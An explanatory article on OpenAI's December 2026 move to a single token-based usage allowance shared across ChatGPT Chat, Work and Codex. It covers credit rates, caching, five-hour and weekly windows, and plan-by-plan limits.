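# The shared usage allowance for ChatGPT and Codex (December 2026)

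## Chat, Work and Codex, and the plan to merge their limits

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, an AI assistant, and Codex, a coding agent. A ChatGPT subscription includes limited use of both. Until late 2026, ordinary conversation had one set of limits, and long tasks and programming had a separate allowance. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would have a single allowance for everything from December, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The change accompanies a redesign of ChatGPT that merges two of its modes, Chat and Work.

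### What Chat, Work and Codex do

Chat is the version of ChatGPT that most people know. The user types a question and gets an answer, often within seconds. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* recommends Chat for searching, brainstorming and everyday questions.

Work is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, and uses the result to choose the next step, until it finishes the task or the user intervenes. OpenAI introduced Work on 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), Work can stay with a project for hours by breaking it into smaller steps. In one of the post's examples, a single request has Work turn customer research into a campaign brief, use the brief to make marketing material, and then adapt the material for different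 markets. Going by Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), Work usually produces documents, spreadsheets, presentations, reports and websites.

Codex is also an agent, but for software. It writes and debugs code, runs tests and reviews other people's changes. It is older than Work, which uses its technology. According to OpenAI's launch post, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week by July, more than a million of them for something other than software development. Work was partly a product for those people, and gave them much the same technology with an interface for office tasks.

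Since July, one desktop app has included Chat, Work and Codex. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a switch between ChatGPT and Codex, and a choice within ChatGPT between Chat and Work, according to its *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026). OpenAI now wants to remove the choice between Chat and Work.

### Tokens, and why an agent uses so many

In English text a token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and a hundred tokens make about 75 words. Images and other data become tokens too. The model processes all the tokens in its context, then generates its answer one token at a time. The context is everything the model has available when it answers, including the question, earlier turns of the conversation, files and tool results. Every token takes some computing, and a large model uses more per token than a small one.

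A short exchange in Chat might consist of a 50-token question and a 300-token answer, 350 tokens in all. An agent's hour looks very different. Suppose that it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, that every step adds 2,000 tokens of results and notes, and that it takes 60 steps. At each step the model needs the whole history so far, so the tokens it processes add up to

60 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 59) = 600,000 + 3,540,000 = 4,140,000.

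That is almost 12,000 times the short exchange. Doubling the number of steps to 120 brings the total to 15.5 million tokens, nearly four times as much, because the history keeps growing while the agent works. These figures are invented, and the real gap in computing is smaller than the gap in tokens because AI companies store the results of processing a text, so processing it again takes a fraction of the computing. Even with a generous allowance for this, an hour of agent work takes far more computing than a quick answer.

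Reasoning models also increase usage because they generate a long working-out before they answer, and an agent may do this at every step. An agent may also add to usage by handing parts of the job to other agents. In its guide for subscribers, *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, OpenAI says that larger inputs and outputs, higher reasoning settings and tasks with several steps use more of an allowance. It also warns that the allowance does not correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks.

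This is why merging Chat and Work raises the question of limits. A cap on messages works reasonably well as long as each message uses about the same amount of computing. When the same text box can produce either a two-line answer or an afternoon of agent work, the number of messages is a poor measure of the computing used.

### Which limits were separate

Work shared a usage pool with Codex from its first day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*, two smaller products, ChatGPT for Excel and Workspace Agents, also used that pool. Chat had separate message limits that varied by plan and model.

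The limits are so separate that OpenAI meters the same model in two ways. GPT-6 Astra, a large model that OpenAI launched in September 2026, is called GPT-6 Pro in Chat, where it has message limits and is available to subscribers on Pro and some other plans. In Work and Codex, it uses the shared allowance instead. Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work and Codex but not GPT-6 Pro in Chat.

Keverenge (2026) described a practical advantage of separate limits for heavy users in *ChatGPT and Codex to share usage limits starting in December*, written for Android Authority. Someone who had used up their Codex allowance building an app could switch to Chat and keep working on the problem with one of its Thinking models, which are slower and reason before answering. Under the new arrangement, both draw on the same allowance, so a user who runs out can't continue with either. Only Instant, ChatGPT's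 fast setting, doesn't count towards it.

| Activity | Limit before the change | Limit after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with Instant | Chat's own limits | None from the shared allowance |
| Chat with slower reasoning models | Chat's own message limits | Shared allowance |
| Work | Allowance in common with Codex | Shared allowance |
| Codex | Allowance in common with Work | Shared allowance |

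The table shows that Work and Codex had shared an allowance since July. The allowance OpenAI announced as "shared across ChatGPT and Codex" therefore adds Chat, not Codex.

### Which plans the change covers

OpenAI named the Plus, Pro and Business plans in its announcement. Plus and Pro are subscriptions for individuals. Pro is the more expensive and comes in tiers at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Business is for teams, whose members have either Standard or Premium seats. OpenAI did not distinguish between the Pro tiers or the kinds of seat, so the announcement presumably applies to all of them.

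Free and Go, the plans below Plus, are not on the list, and OpenAI has not announced a shared allowance for them. Both include Codex, with limits that vary by plan, according to OpenAI's Codex help page. At the July launch, OpenAI also made Work available to Free users in the desktop app.

Enterprise and Edu, the plans for large organisations and for education, are also missing and have their own system. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, administrators set a monthly limit for each user, in credits or dollars depending on the contract, and can cap the whole organisation's spending separately.

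### What OpenAI announced, and when

OpenAI announced the plan on a short Help Center page, *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Starting in December, the three plans' allowance "will be shared across ChatGPT and Codex". The only reason OpenAI gives is that it is bringing the agent abilities of Work into the main ChatGPT experience. It defines tokens as "the units of information a model processes and generates" and says that consumption will depend on the model and the task. Subscribers will find their combined remaining usage in the settings, and those who run out can wait for a reset, move to a higher plan or buy credits.

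OpenAI also expects that most users will not have to wait for a reset *more often* than they do now. Keverenge restated this as an expectation that most users would reach their limits *less often* than today, which is a considerably stronger claim. OpenAI did not publish the size of the new allowance, so subscribers could not check either version.

The first notice of the plan dates from 31 October 2026. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT部分功能将与Codex共享额度* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, gave that date for the announcement and summarised the Help Center text almost point by point. The newspaper published it shortly after nine in the morning on 1 November, Chinese time, when it was still the evening of 31 October in California. Mangalam (2026), in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, covered the merger for Digital Trends on 2 November, and the Turkish technology site Webrazzi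 followed a day later. Keverenge was still calling the Help Center page "new" on 25 November.

The notice cannot have been up for long by then. On 29 October OpenAI raised the Work and Codex allowance on the Pro plans and Business Premium seats, and the entry for that change in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) treats the allowance as a separate pool. The release notes mention no merger up to 30 October.

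OpenAI also wrote to users directly, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布额度新规* (2026) early on 2 November, Beijing time. The message gave the timing as "the coming weeks", while the Help Center page gives December, and it described the redesign in more detail. In the merged version, users can discuss an idea and then have ChatGPT build the website or presentation in the same place, using their own files and plugins. OpenAI said it would test this on a small share of users and widen the group gradually, depending on their feedback.

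Codex keeps its own view in the desktop app, which users will still open from the menu. Under the present design, its history is separate from ChatGPT's, but work done in the Codex view counts against the same allowance as everything else.

OpenAI renamed its previous desktop app ChatGPT Classic when it released the new one in July, and it will also retire Classic on 30 January 2027, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026).

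### How far the change had come by early December

On 24 November, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote on X that the company had begun rolling out the merged version to a small group of Pro users, ahead of a wider release. Keverenge noticed that the post did not mention the shared allowance. Around 29 November, a Hindi report in the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026) still described a test of the merged version with selected Pro subscribers.

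In December, some coverage began to treat the change as complete. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits*, wrote on 1 December for the Pakistani site Paktechstan that one allowance now covered both chatting and coding. The article is weak evidence for that claim. It presents the common pool for Work and Codex as new, although that pool dated from July, and Faisal seems to have confused the old arrangement with the new one. Faisal also writes that OpenAI is still extending the merged version to more Pro subscribers during December, which is hard to reconcile with a change that has already reached everyone on three plans.

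OpenAI's help pages suggest a slower pace. On 1 December the company still told desktop users to choose between Chat and Work with a toggle, and it described the models in regular Chat as unchanged. On 5 December its guide to Astra usage still listed message limits for GPT-6 Pro in Chat that were "separate from the shared Work and Codex allowance".

Some of this guide is old, including its advice on choosing a model, which still recommends the GPT-5.6 family from July. But the guide also refers readers elsewhere for the GPT-6.2 models, which came out in November, so OpenAI has revised it since then. Once the two limits were no longer separate, a statement that they were would mislead every paying subscriber, so OpenAI would probably correct it early.

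On this evidence, most Plus, Pro and Business subscribers probably still had separate limits for Chat on 5 December, and the merged version had reached only part of the Pro plan. It is less clear how OpenAI was metering usage in the test. Keverenge wrote that some users might see the changes before December while the company gathered feedback, so Chat may already have been drawing on the shared allowance for some people in the test. OpenAI had promised only that the change would start in December, without giving an exact start date or a date by which all three plans would have the new allowance.

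## What counts against the shared allowance

OpenAI has not published a formula for the shared allowance. It does publish one for credits, the prepaid usage that subscribers can buy when their allowance runs out. For Work and Codex, the credit formula is based on tokens. The credit formula is the best available guide to how much of the allowance a request will use.

### From prompt to deduction

Suppose a subscriber gives Work a report and asks for a summary, with one figure checked on the web. The model first reads OpenAI's instructions, the request and the report, which total 20,000 tokens in this invented example. It then generates 500 tokens, including reasoning and a search request. ChatGPT runs the search and adds 4,500 tokens of results, bringing the context to 25,000 tokens. The model uses this context to generate another 2,000 tokens of reasoning and summary.

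OpenAI's credit rate card for Business, Enterprise and Edu has separate rates for three kinds of token. Input tokens are new text for the model. Cached input tokens are text the model has already processed, so OpenAI can reuse the stored result. Output tokens are the ones the model generates. In the example, the first 20,000 tokens are input at the first step and cached input at the second. The search request and its results are new input at the second step. The totals are 25,000 input tokens, 20,000 cached input tokens and 2,500 output tokens.

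To get the price in credits, OpenAI multiplies each number by its rate and adds the results. If the allowance works the same way, then

share used = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ allowance.

These were some of the rates at the beginning of December, in credits per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
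| GPT-6.2 Astra | 200 | 10 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 250 | 25 | 1,250 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.5 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 10 | 500 |

With GPT-6.2 Sol, the example uses 1.25 credits for input, 0.05 for cached input and 0.625 for output, or about 1.9 in all. With GPT-6.2 Astra it uses 7.7, because every Astra rate is four times the Sol rate. OpenAI says a typical Codex task with GPT-6.2 Sol uses between 2 and 15 credits, so this example is a small job.

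The last step is to divide by the size of the allowance, but OpenAI has not published that size. If the allowance were worth 1,000 credits, the request would use about 0.2% of it with Sol and 0.8% with Astra.

### Whether included usage follows the credit rates

OpenAI does not confirm that it weights included usage by these rates. The rate card applies to organisations, and Plus and Pro subscribers have a separate price list for credits in Work and Codex. But the scale is probably the same, because OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* lists the same rates for ChatGPT's Excel and PowerPoint add-ons as organisations have.

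OpenAI's estimates of how many messages fit into an allowance also suggest this. In OpenAI's guide to Astra usage, an allowance that covers up to 150 messages with GPT-6 Sol covers up to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model. That is 20 times as many, and Luna's rates are exactly a twentieth of Sol's. The same allowance covers up to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, so an Astra message uses about 3.3 times as much of it as a Sol message, although Astra's rates are five times as high. Astra may need fewer tokens per message, which would explain the gap. An older price list, which a few Enterprise customers still use, has almost the same ratio, with an average of 16 credits for an Astra message and 5 for a Sol message.

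There are documented exceptions in which included usage and purchased credits are counted differently. According to OpenAI's help page on Work and Codex, Ultrafast, a speed setting for some expensive plans, uses the included allowance at six times the normal rate with the GPT-6.2 models, but purchased credits at three times the normal rate until the end of February 2027. A recent discount on GPT-5.6 Sol applied only to purchased credits. OpenAI adds no surcharge for long contexts when GPT-6.1 Sol draws on included usage, while purchased credits follow their own pricing rules.

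The credit rates are therefore a reasonable estimate of how Astra and Sol compare at normal speed, but OpenAI could use other weights when it adds Chat to the allowance. OpenAI can also miscount usage. 虎嗅网's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI corrected an error in its metering of GPT-6.2.

### What makes a request expensive

The choice of model has the largest effect on the price of a token. New input and output tokens cost four times as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6.2 Sol, and 80 times as much as with GPT-6 Luna. The difference per task is often smaller. On the older price list, an average message costs about 9 credits with GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 with GPT-6.2 Sol, a little over twice as much.

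OpenAI says that more advanced models generally use more of the allowance. This holds within one generation of models but not always between generations. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, costs twice as much per token as the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, so a subscriber who stays with the older model to save usage may well use more of the allowance.

Output uses more of the allowance per token than input. On the GPT-6.2 models, generating 1,000 tokens uses as much as reading 5,000 new tokens or 100,000 cached ones. Asking for a shorter answer can therefore save more than cutting a few paragraphs from the prompt.

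Reasoning effort matters for the same reason. OpenAI's dollar price list for Enterprise has the same token prices at every reasoning level, so a higher level raises the cost only by making the model process or generate more tokens. The rate cards don't price reasoning separately, and it presumably counts as output, as it does in OpenAI's service for developers. If a higher level added 7,500 tokens of reasoning before the summary in the example, the price with Sol would rise from 1.9 to 3.8 credits, even if the summary stayed the same length. OpenAI warns that higher effort does not always produce a better result, and suggests that people who use Sol at High try Astra at Low or Medium. Astra at Low can outperform Sol at High, but it uses less of the allowance only if it needs less than a quarter as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output.

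Token metering is a change for Chat. When an organisation pays for Chat in credits, a message with GPT-6.2 costs 10 credits at Medium, High or Extra High, however long the answer. At Sol's token rates, 10 credits would pay for 40,000 tokens of output, far more than most answers need. Under token metering, a quick question at Medium should cost a fraction of 10 credits, while a question about several long files at Extra High could cost more than 10. This comparison covers only credit prices. Plus and Pro subscribers have had message limits in Chat instead.

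Tools add to usage mostly because their results become input for every later step, so a search that returns ten long web pages is likely to use more of the allowance than one that returns a short table. The rate card has no general fee for each search or command in Work and Codex. Tasks in Codex Cloud, which run on OpenAI's computers, can use more of the allowance than local ones, though OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* rules out a separate charge for standard cloud environments at launch. When a second model checks whether Codex may carry out an action without asking the user, the check does not count against the allowance.

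Subagents, the helpers to which an agent gives parts of a job, count against the allowance at OpenAI's normal token rates. Ultra, the highest reasoning setting, may start additional agents but has no rate of its own. How much of the allowance it uses depends on the model and on all the tokens that the main agent and its subagents use. If Work gave two subagents jobs the size of the example, the total would be roughly three times as high. The exact figure would depend on how much of the same material each subagent had to read, which OpenAI's usage guides do not cover.

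Speed settings multiply the rate without changing the number of tokens. Fast mode usually uses twice as many credits as normal speed. OpenAI says it also uses more of the included allowance, but the usage guide doesn't list a multiplier for this. Until the end of 2026, Business subscribers can use Fast mode at the normal rate with both included usage and credits. Ultrafast uses the included allowance at six times the normal rate with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and eight times with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It is available on the $500 Pro plan and, for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex, on the $200 plan. With Ultrafast, the GPT-6.2 Sol example would use the same amount of the allowance as 11.6 credits' worth of work at normal speed.

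According to OpenAI, a task may count against the shared allowance even if Work or Codex makes a mistake or does not finish it.

### Long conversations and cached input

The growing history that makes agents expensive also affects ordinary conversations. Suppose that each turn consists of a 400-token question and a 600-token answer. In the first turn the model handles 1,000 tokens. In the second it handles the first turn again plus 1,000 new tokens, so 2,000, and in the tenth it handles 10,000. In total, ten turns come to

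1,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens.

Ten separate conversations with the same questions and answers would come to 10,000. The difference is all old text.

Caching removes most of this difference from the bill. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, cached input is charged at a twentieth of the normal input rate. The last row of the table assumes the best case, in which all the old text comes from the cache.

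| | Input | Cached input | Output | Credits with GPT-6.2 Sol | Credits with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate conversations | 4,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 1.70 | 6.80 |
| One conversation without caching | 49,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 3.95 | 15.80 |
| One conversation with caching | 4,000 | 45,000 | 6,000 | 1.81 | 7.25 |

The single conversation uses 5.5 times as many tokens as the ten separate ones but costs only 7% more with caching, compared with more than twice as much without it. The 7% figure is the best case, and how close a real conversation comes to it depends on how long OpenAI keeps the stored results and how much of the old text it can reuse. The rate cards don't settle either point, though OpenAI says storing text in the cache is free in Codex.

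Agents have far more history than this. The hypothetical hour of agent work in the previous section, with 60 steps, required the model to process 4.14 million tokens, of which only 128,000 were new. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the input would cost 207 credits if nothing came from the cache and about 16 if all the old text did. Even with perfect caching, the cost grows faster than the work. Doubling the job to 120 steps roughly triples the input cost, to about 50 credits.

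The model's context window limits this growth. It is 500,000 tokens by default for GPT-6.1 Sol in Work and Codex, and Codex can compact a long history automatically. Starting a new conversation for an unrelated task also helps, but it makes less sense in the middle of a task because the model would have to read the same files again at the full input rate.

### Instant, and what happens when ChatGPT decides to think

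OpenAI's notice exempts only "Instant chat". The company also told users in early November that their current plan included unlimited Instant, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，重度用户或更快耗尽使用额度* (2026). According to the same article, a spokesperson later confirmed this to TechCrunch and added that Instant would keep working after the allowance ran out.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes Business subscribers' access to Instant as "virtually unlimited" but lists prohibited uses such as automatic data extraction, account sharing and resale. OpenAI may temporarily restrict an account it suspects of misuse.

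The exemption depends on the setting, not the model. In Chat, GPT-6 Sol powers Instant as well as Medium, High and Extra High when the user selects GPT-6. The same question to the same model can therefore count against the shared allowance at Medium but not at Instant.

It therefore matters whether the user or ChatGPT chooses the setting. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT used to have an option called Auto, which switched from Instant to a Thinking model when a question looked complex. Business subscribers still have a similar option called Higher intelligence. OpenAI warns that with this option, ChatGPT may use the reasoning allowance "even while Instant remains selected". Likewise, a message that ChatGPT moves from Instant to Medium costs as many credits as any other Medium message. Such a message will presumably also count against the shared allowance, but OpenAI has not said so.

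Plus and Pro subscribers are less likely to have this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that the Higher intelligence setting isn't available to them on the web and that they should choose the thinking level themselves. What seems to be an earlier version of the page said explicitly that Instant did not switch to a higher level on these plans, even if the user asked ChatGPT to "think harder". That sentence was gone by 4 December, but OpenAI may have just shortened the page, so the removal is weak evidence that Instant now works differently.

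It is also unclear how far the exemption will reach after the merger of Chat and Work, for example when someone with Instant selected asks ChatGPT to build a website. OpenAI's promise covers "Instant chat", and its page for Business subscribers excludes Work, Codex and other tools from unlimited access. So agent work would probably count against the allowance, whatever setting the conversation started with.

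### Images, voice, files and deep research

OpenAI's notice does not mention images, voice, file analysis or deep research. Other OpenAI pages describe how the company treats them under the current arrangement.

OpenAI says image generation in Chat has its own limits and reset times, which don't apply to Codex. For organisations that pay with credits, the rate card lists token rates for images that Work or Codex makes with GPT-Image-2. Image output costs 750 credits per million tokens, three times as much as text from GPT-6.2 Sol.

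Voice in ordinary Chat has separate limits and does not use the Codex allowance. In Work on the web and on phones, a voice conversation uses minutes from the daily voice allowance, but tasks started by voice count the same as typed ones. On the desktop, tasks started by voice also draw on the allowance for Work and Codex. Since 9 September, voice in ChatGPT has also been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, according to OpenAI's release notes, and the limits for those models depend on the plan. OpenAI hasn't explained whether those answers will draw on the shared allowance in future.

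File uploads in ChatGPT have their own limits, which don't apply to Codex. But when a model in Work or Codex reads a file, the text becomes part of its input, and OpenAI says larger inputs increase usage. It is unclear from the notice whether analysing a file with Instant in Chat will be as free as an ordinary Instant conversation.

Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a long report, costs a fixed 50 credits per task for organisations that pay with credits. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, 50 credits would buy a million tokens of new input or 200,000 of output. Work can also do research, billed by the token, so a subscriber may already pay for similar reports in two ways. OpenAI has not announced whether deep research will keep a separate limit on the three plans.

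On Plus and Pro, the add-ons for Excel, Word and PowerPoint also draw on the shared allowance, where they are available. OpenAI says a typical message uses 5 to 20 credits in Excel and 10 to 50 in PowerPoint. Some other companies' apps can also use the allowance, but only if the subscriber turns this on.

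## How much each plan allows, and over what period

OpenAI sets both a five-hour and a weekly limit on Work and Codex use for some plans, and only a weekly limit for others. It has not published new limits for the shared allowance, so the existing ones are the best guide to how it might work.

### How the two windows work together

A five-hour window starts with the subscriber's first message in Work or Codex and ends five hours later, however much they do in between. According to OpenAI's guide to Astra usage, the next window starts with the first message after the previous window ends.

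The weekly window also starts with a request and renews about seven days later. Two people on the same plan can therefore have different reset days, as FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) points out. A free or paid reset from OpenAI can also move the date.

Every request counts towards both the five-hour limit and the weekly limit, and a subscriber needs some allowance left in both to continue. OpenAI has not published the ratio between the two, so the figures here are invented. If the five-hour limit were a sixth of the weekly limit, a request that used 12% of the five-hour limit would use 2% of the weekly one.

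A subscriber who starts a large job at 9:00 on Monday might reach the five-hour limit at 10:30. They then have to wait until 14:00, although five-sixths of the week's allowance is left. If they use up two full windows a day from Monday to Wednesday, the weekly allowance is gone by Wednesday evening. On Thursday morning they have a full five-hour allowance again, but they still can't use Work or Codex until 9:00 the following Monday unless they buy more usage or have a reset available.

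The first message starts the window, so sending one early can make the next window available sooner. Someone who plans to start heavy work at noon could send a short message at 8:00. The window would then end at 13:00, and they would have a new one an hour into the work. If they sent nothing before noon, the first window would last until 17:00.

Plus and Business Standard have a five-hour limit as well as a weekly one. Pro 100, Pro 200, Pro 500 and Business Premium have no five-hour limit, so their subscribers can use a whole week's allowance in one day.

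### Why the five-hour limit went away and came back

The five-hour limit existed before Work. According to VentureBeat, it applied to Codex on both Plus and the new $100 Pro plan in April 2026, and OpenAI warned that weekly limits might apply too.

OpenAI removed the five-hour limit on 13 July, a few days after it launched Work and the GPT-5.6 models. For the next six weeks, subscribers had only the weekly limit. Mendes reports in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that OpenAI also reset the weekly limit early several times that summer to celebrate milestones such as another million users. Subscribers who used up their weekly allowance in a few days sometimes got a new one for free.

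The limit returned for Plus on 25 August. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus* gives the same date. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, had announced the return on X the evening before and said OpenAI had already postponed it once.

Sottiaux gave two reasons. One was to "smoothen the load on our compute", which would let OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous. OpenAI needs enough computing capacity for the busiest hours, and a five-hour limit restricts how much each subscriber can use in those hours, so the same hardware can support a larger weekly total. The other was that many Plus subscribers are new or casual users, who were accidentally using up a week's allowance and were then confused.

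Both reasons are plausible, but the limit doesn't help every subscriber. Someone who saves their allowance for one long day of work gains nothing from protection against accidents. A warning, or a limit that users could turn off, would have addressed accidents while restricting users less, but it would have done little to reduce the load on OpenAI's computers.

Sottiaux exempted the $100 and $200 Pro plans "for the upcoming months". This fits the second reason better than the first, because one Pro subscriber can put far more load on the system in an afternoon than one Plus subscriber. There may be many more Plus subscribers, though, so their combined load could still matter more. In *Bad news*, Gangwar (2026) took the wording to mean that Pro might get a five-hour limit within a couple of months. By early December this had not happened, and OpenAI's guide still says that all three Pro plans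 "currently" have no such limit.

The limit's history is less clear for Business Standard seats. Sottiaux's post named only Plus, but OpenAI's current pages give message estimates for Standard seats "per 5-hour window", so these seats have the limit now. They may have got it back at the same time as Plus, or they may never have lost it.

OpenAI's *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026), published on 10 August, advertised "no five-hour usage limit" as an advantage of the new seats. This suggests that Standard seats still had the limit or were about to get it back, since otherwise its absence would not be an advantage. Plus had no five-hour limit at that point either. Premium seats went on sale on 25 August, the day the limit returned for Plus, which fits either explanation.

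### Prices and limits by plan

The table lists the last known limits before the merger. Business prices are per user on a monthly contract. IT Brief New Zealand reports a price of $125 for a Premium seat, five times the price of a Standard seat.

| Plan | Price per month | Five-hour limit in Work and Codex | Size of the Work and Codex allowance | GPT-6 Pro messages in Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
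| Plus | $20 | Yes | 5–45 messages with GPT-6 Astra per five hours | Not included |
| Business Standard | $25 | Yes | 5–45 messages with GPT-6 Astra per five hours | 15 a month |
| Business Premium | $125 | No | Five times Standard at launch, increased in October | 50 a week |
| Pro 100 | $100 | No | Doubled in October | Included, with a limit |
| Pro 200 | $200 | No | More than Pro 100 | Included, with a limit |
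| Pro 500 | $500 | No | The largest of the Pro plans, doubled in October | Included, with a limit |

The number of messages depends heavily on the model. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send the following number of local messages, which are requests that Work or Codex carries out on the user's own computer:

| Model | Messages per five hours on Plus |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 |
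| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 |

Business Standard has the same estimates, except that another OpenAI page gives 15–150 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide has no estimates for the GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6.2 Astra has lower credit rates than GPT-6 Astra, so the same allowance might cover a few more messages, but only if OpenAI weights included usage the way it sets credit rates.

The reported minimum of five Astra messages in five hours is correct, but it is the low end of a wide range. Each message uses 20% of the limit if five exhaust it, and about 2% if 45 do. A message in Work or Codex can start a job that lasts an hour, so five messages may complete an afternoon's work, or they may all be failed attempts to fix the same bug. OpenAI says that the ranges are estimates, not guarantees, so a subscriber could get fewer than five. Standard seats include only "limited Astra usage" within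 their allowance, whereas Premium seats can use their whole allowance on Astra.

OpenAI's estimates cover only five hours. A subscriber who multiplies them by the number of working days will probably overestimate their allowance, because they may reach the weekly limit before using that much.

Chat's limits are harder to compare across plans. The Business limits for GPT-6 Pro in the table are shared with the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so switching models doesn't give a user more messages. On Pro 100 and Pro 500, GPT-6 Pro has a weekly limit.

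The only available figure for ordinary reasoning in Chat dates from the spring. PAS7 Studio, a software company, cited an OpenAI help page that let Plus and Business users send up to 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5.4 Thinking, or about 430 a day. OpenAI has replaced the model several times since then, and the limit may have changed too. If the current limit is close to that, few Plus subscribers will have reached it.

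### The October increase and the cancelled cut to Pro 200

New sign-ups for the $200 plan, Pro 200, reportedly stopped on 10 September. They reopened on 29 September, when OpenAI also introduced Pro 500 at DevDay, its developer conference. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would halve the usage included in Pro 200 from 30 October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*.

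The price was to stay at $200. OpenAI justified the smaller allowance in *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* by saying that its models were becoming more efficient. New subscribers got the smaller allowance immediately. Anyone who had an active Pro 200 subscription between 22 September and the morning of 29 September could keep the old allowance until 29 October.

On 29 October, the last day of the old allowance, OpenAI cancelled the cut. Sottiaux announced in a post that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans and on Business Premium from that day (reproduced in full in McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Sottiaux also wrote that usage on Pro 200 would "stay the same", which seems to contradict the doubling. 凤凰网 noted that some users were confused.

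Pro 200 had two allowances, one larger than the other. 男子ハック's *OpenAI、ChatGPT ProのWorkとCodexの利用枠を2倍に。Pro 200の削減は撤回* (2026), a Japanese report based on OpenAI's release notes and coverage by the technology site BleepingComputer, reports that Pro 100 and Pro 500 subscribers got twice their previous allowance for Work and Codex, while on Pro 200 only subscribers with the smaller allowance did. This brought them up to the larger allowance, which the other Pro 200 subscribers kept. For a long-standing Pro 200 subscriber, the "doubling" therefore meant only that OpenAI did not go ahead with the cut.

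BleepingComputer also attributed the reversal to customer feedback, according to 男子ハック. OpenAI increased the allowance for Business Premium as well, but the release notes don't give a multiple. The only source for the doubling of Premium is Sottiaux's post.

The increase applied automatically, without a new billing period, and covered only Work and Codex. The weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro messages in Chat stayed the same, and usage of dots, OpenAI's personal background agents, still counted separately. Plus and Business Standard were not on the list, and 凤凰网 says the omission of Plus annoyed some Plus subscribers.

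OpenAI did not publish the allowances in tokens or credits before or after the change, so subscribers know that the Pro 100 allowance doubled but not how large it is. A subscriber with twice the allowance may not finish twice as many tasks if they switch to a model or speed that uses more of it.

### What a week of Codex was worth in September

FinOps LLM, a firm that helps companies spend less on AI, has tried to measure the allowance from outside OpenAI. It used the per-token prices that OpenAI charges developers for its API, which lets other programs use its models.

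The method relies on the fact that Codex records the percentage of the weekly limit used alongside each request. FinOps LLM worked out what the requests would have cost through the API, divided that by the percentage points they used, and multiplied by 100:

value of a full week = API cost of the requests ÷ percentage points used × 100.

If a batch of requests would have cost $20 and moved the weekly gauge by 30 points, a full week would be worth about $67. The firm used the list price on the day of each request. It left out weeks in which it used fewer than 30 points, because a small error in the percentage would distort the result.

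It measured 27 weekly windows on the Plus plan between the spring and late September. The median was $67 for the windows since August and $115 for the earlier ones. The last seven were between $61 and $81, which is fairly consistent for this kind of measurement.

The dollar value of a week's allowance fell by more than 40%, from $115 to $67, but according to FinOps LLM the allowance itself probably wasn't cut. In August the default model in Codex changed from GPT-5.5, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, to a Sol model at $2 and $10. At the same number of tokens per week, the value would have fallen by 60% to 67%, to between $38 and $46. It fell less than that, so a week in September contained roughly 1.5 to 1.75 times as many tokens as before, assuming a similar mix of input and output.

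At those Sol prices, $67 buys 33.5 million tokens of new input or 6.7 million tokens of output. Real use mixes the two, and most of an agent's input comes from the cache at a lower price, so the total number of tokens in a Plus week could be much higher.

FinOps LLM says it got $640 of usage from the $20 Plus plan in August, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers on the page. At $67 a week, a month should give about $300. OpenAI's free resets probably account for part of the gap, but the firm doesn't explain it.

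FinOps LLM has not tested the Pro plans. It projected their weekly limits by multiplying the Plus figure by the multiples that OpenAI advertised at the time, five for the $100 plan and twenty for the $200 plan. This gives about $335 and $1,340 a week. The firm warns that the actual limits may not rise as much as the advertised multiples. It found that Anthropic's $200 plan, also labeled "20x", had a weekly limit only 1.5 to 2 times that of Anthropic's $100 plan.

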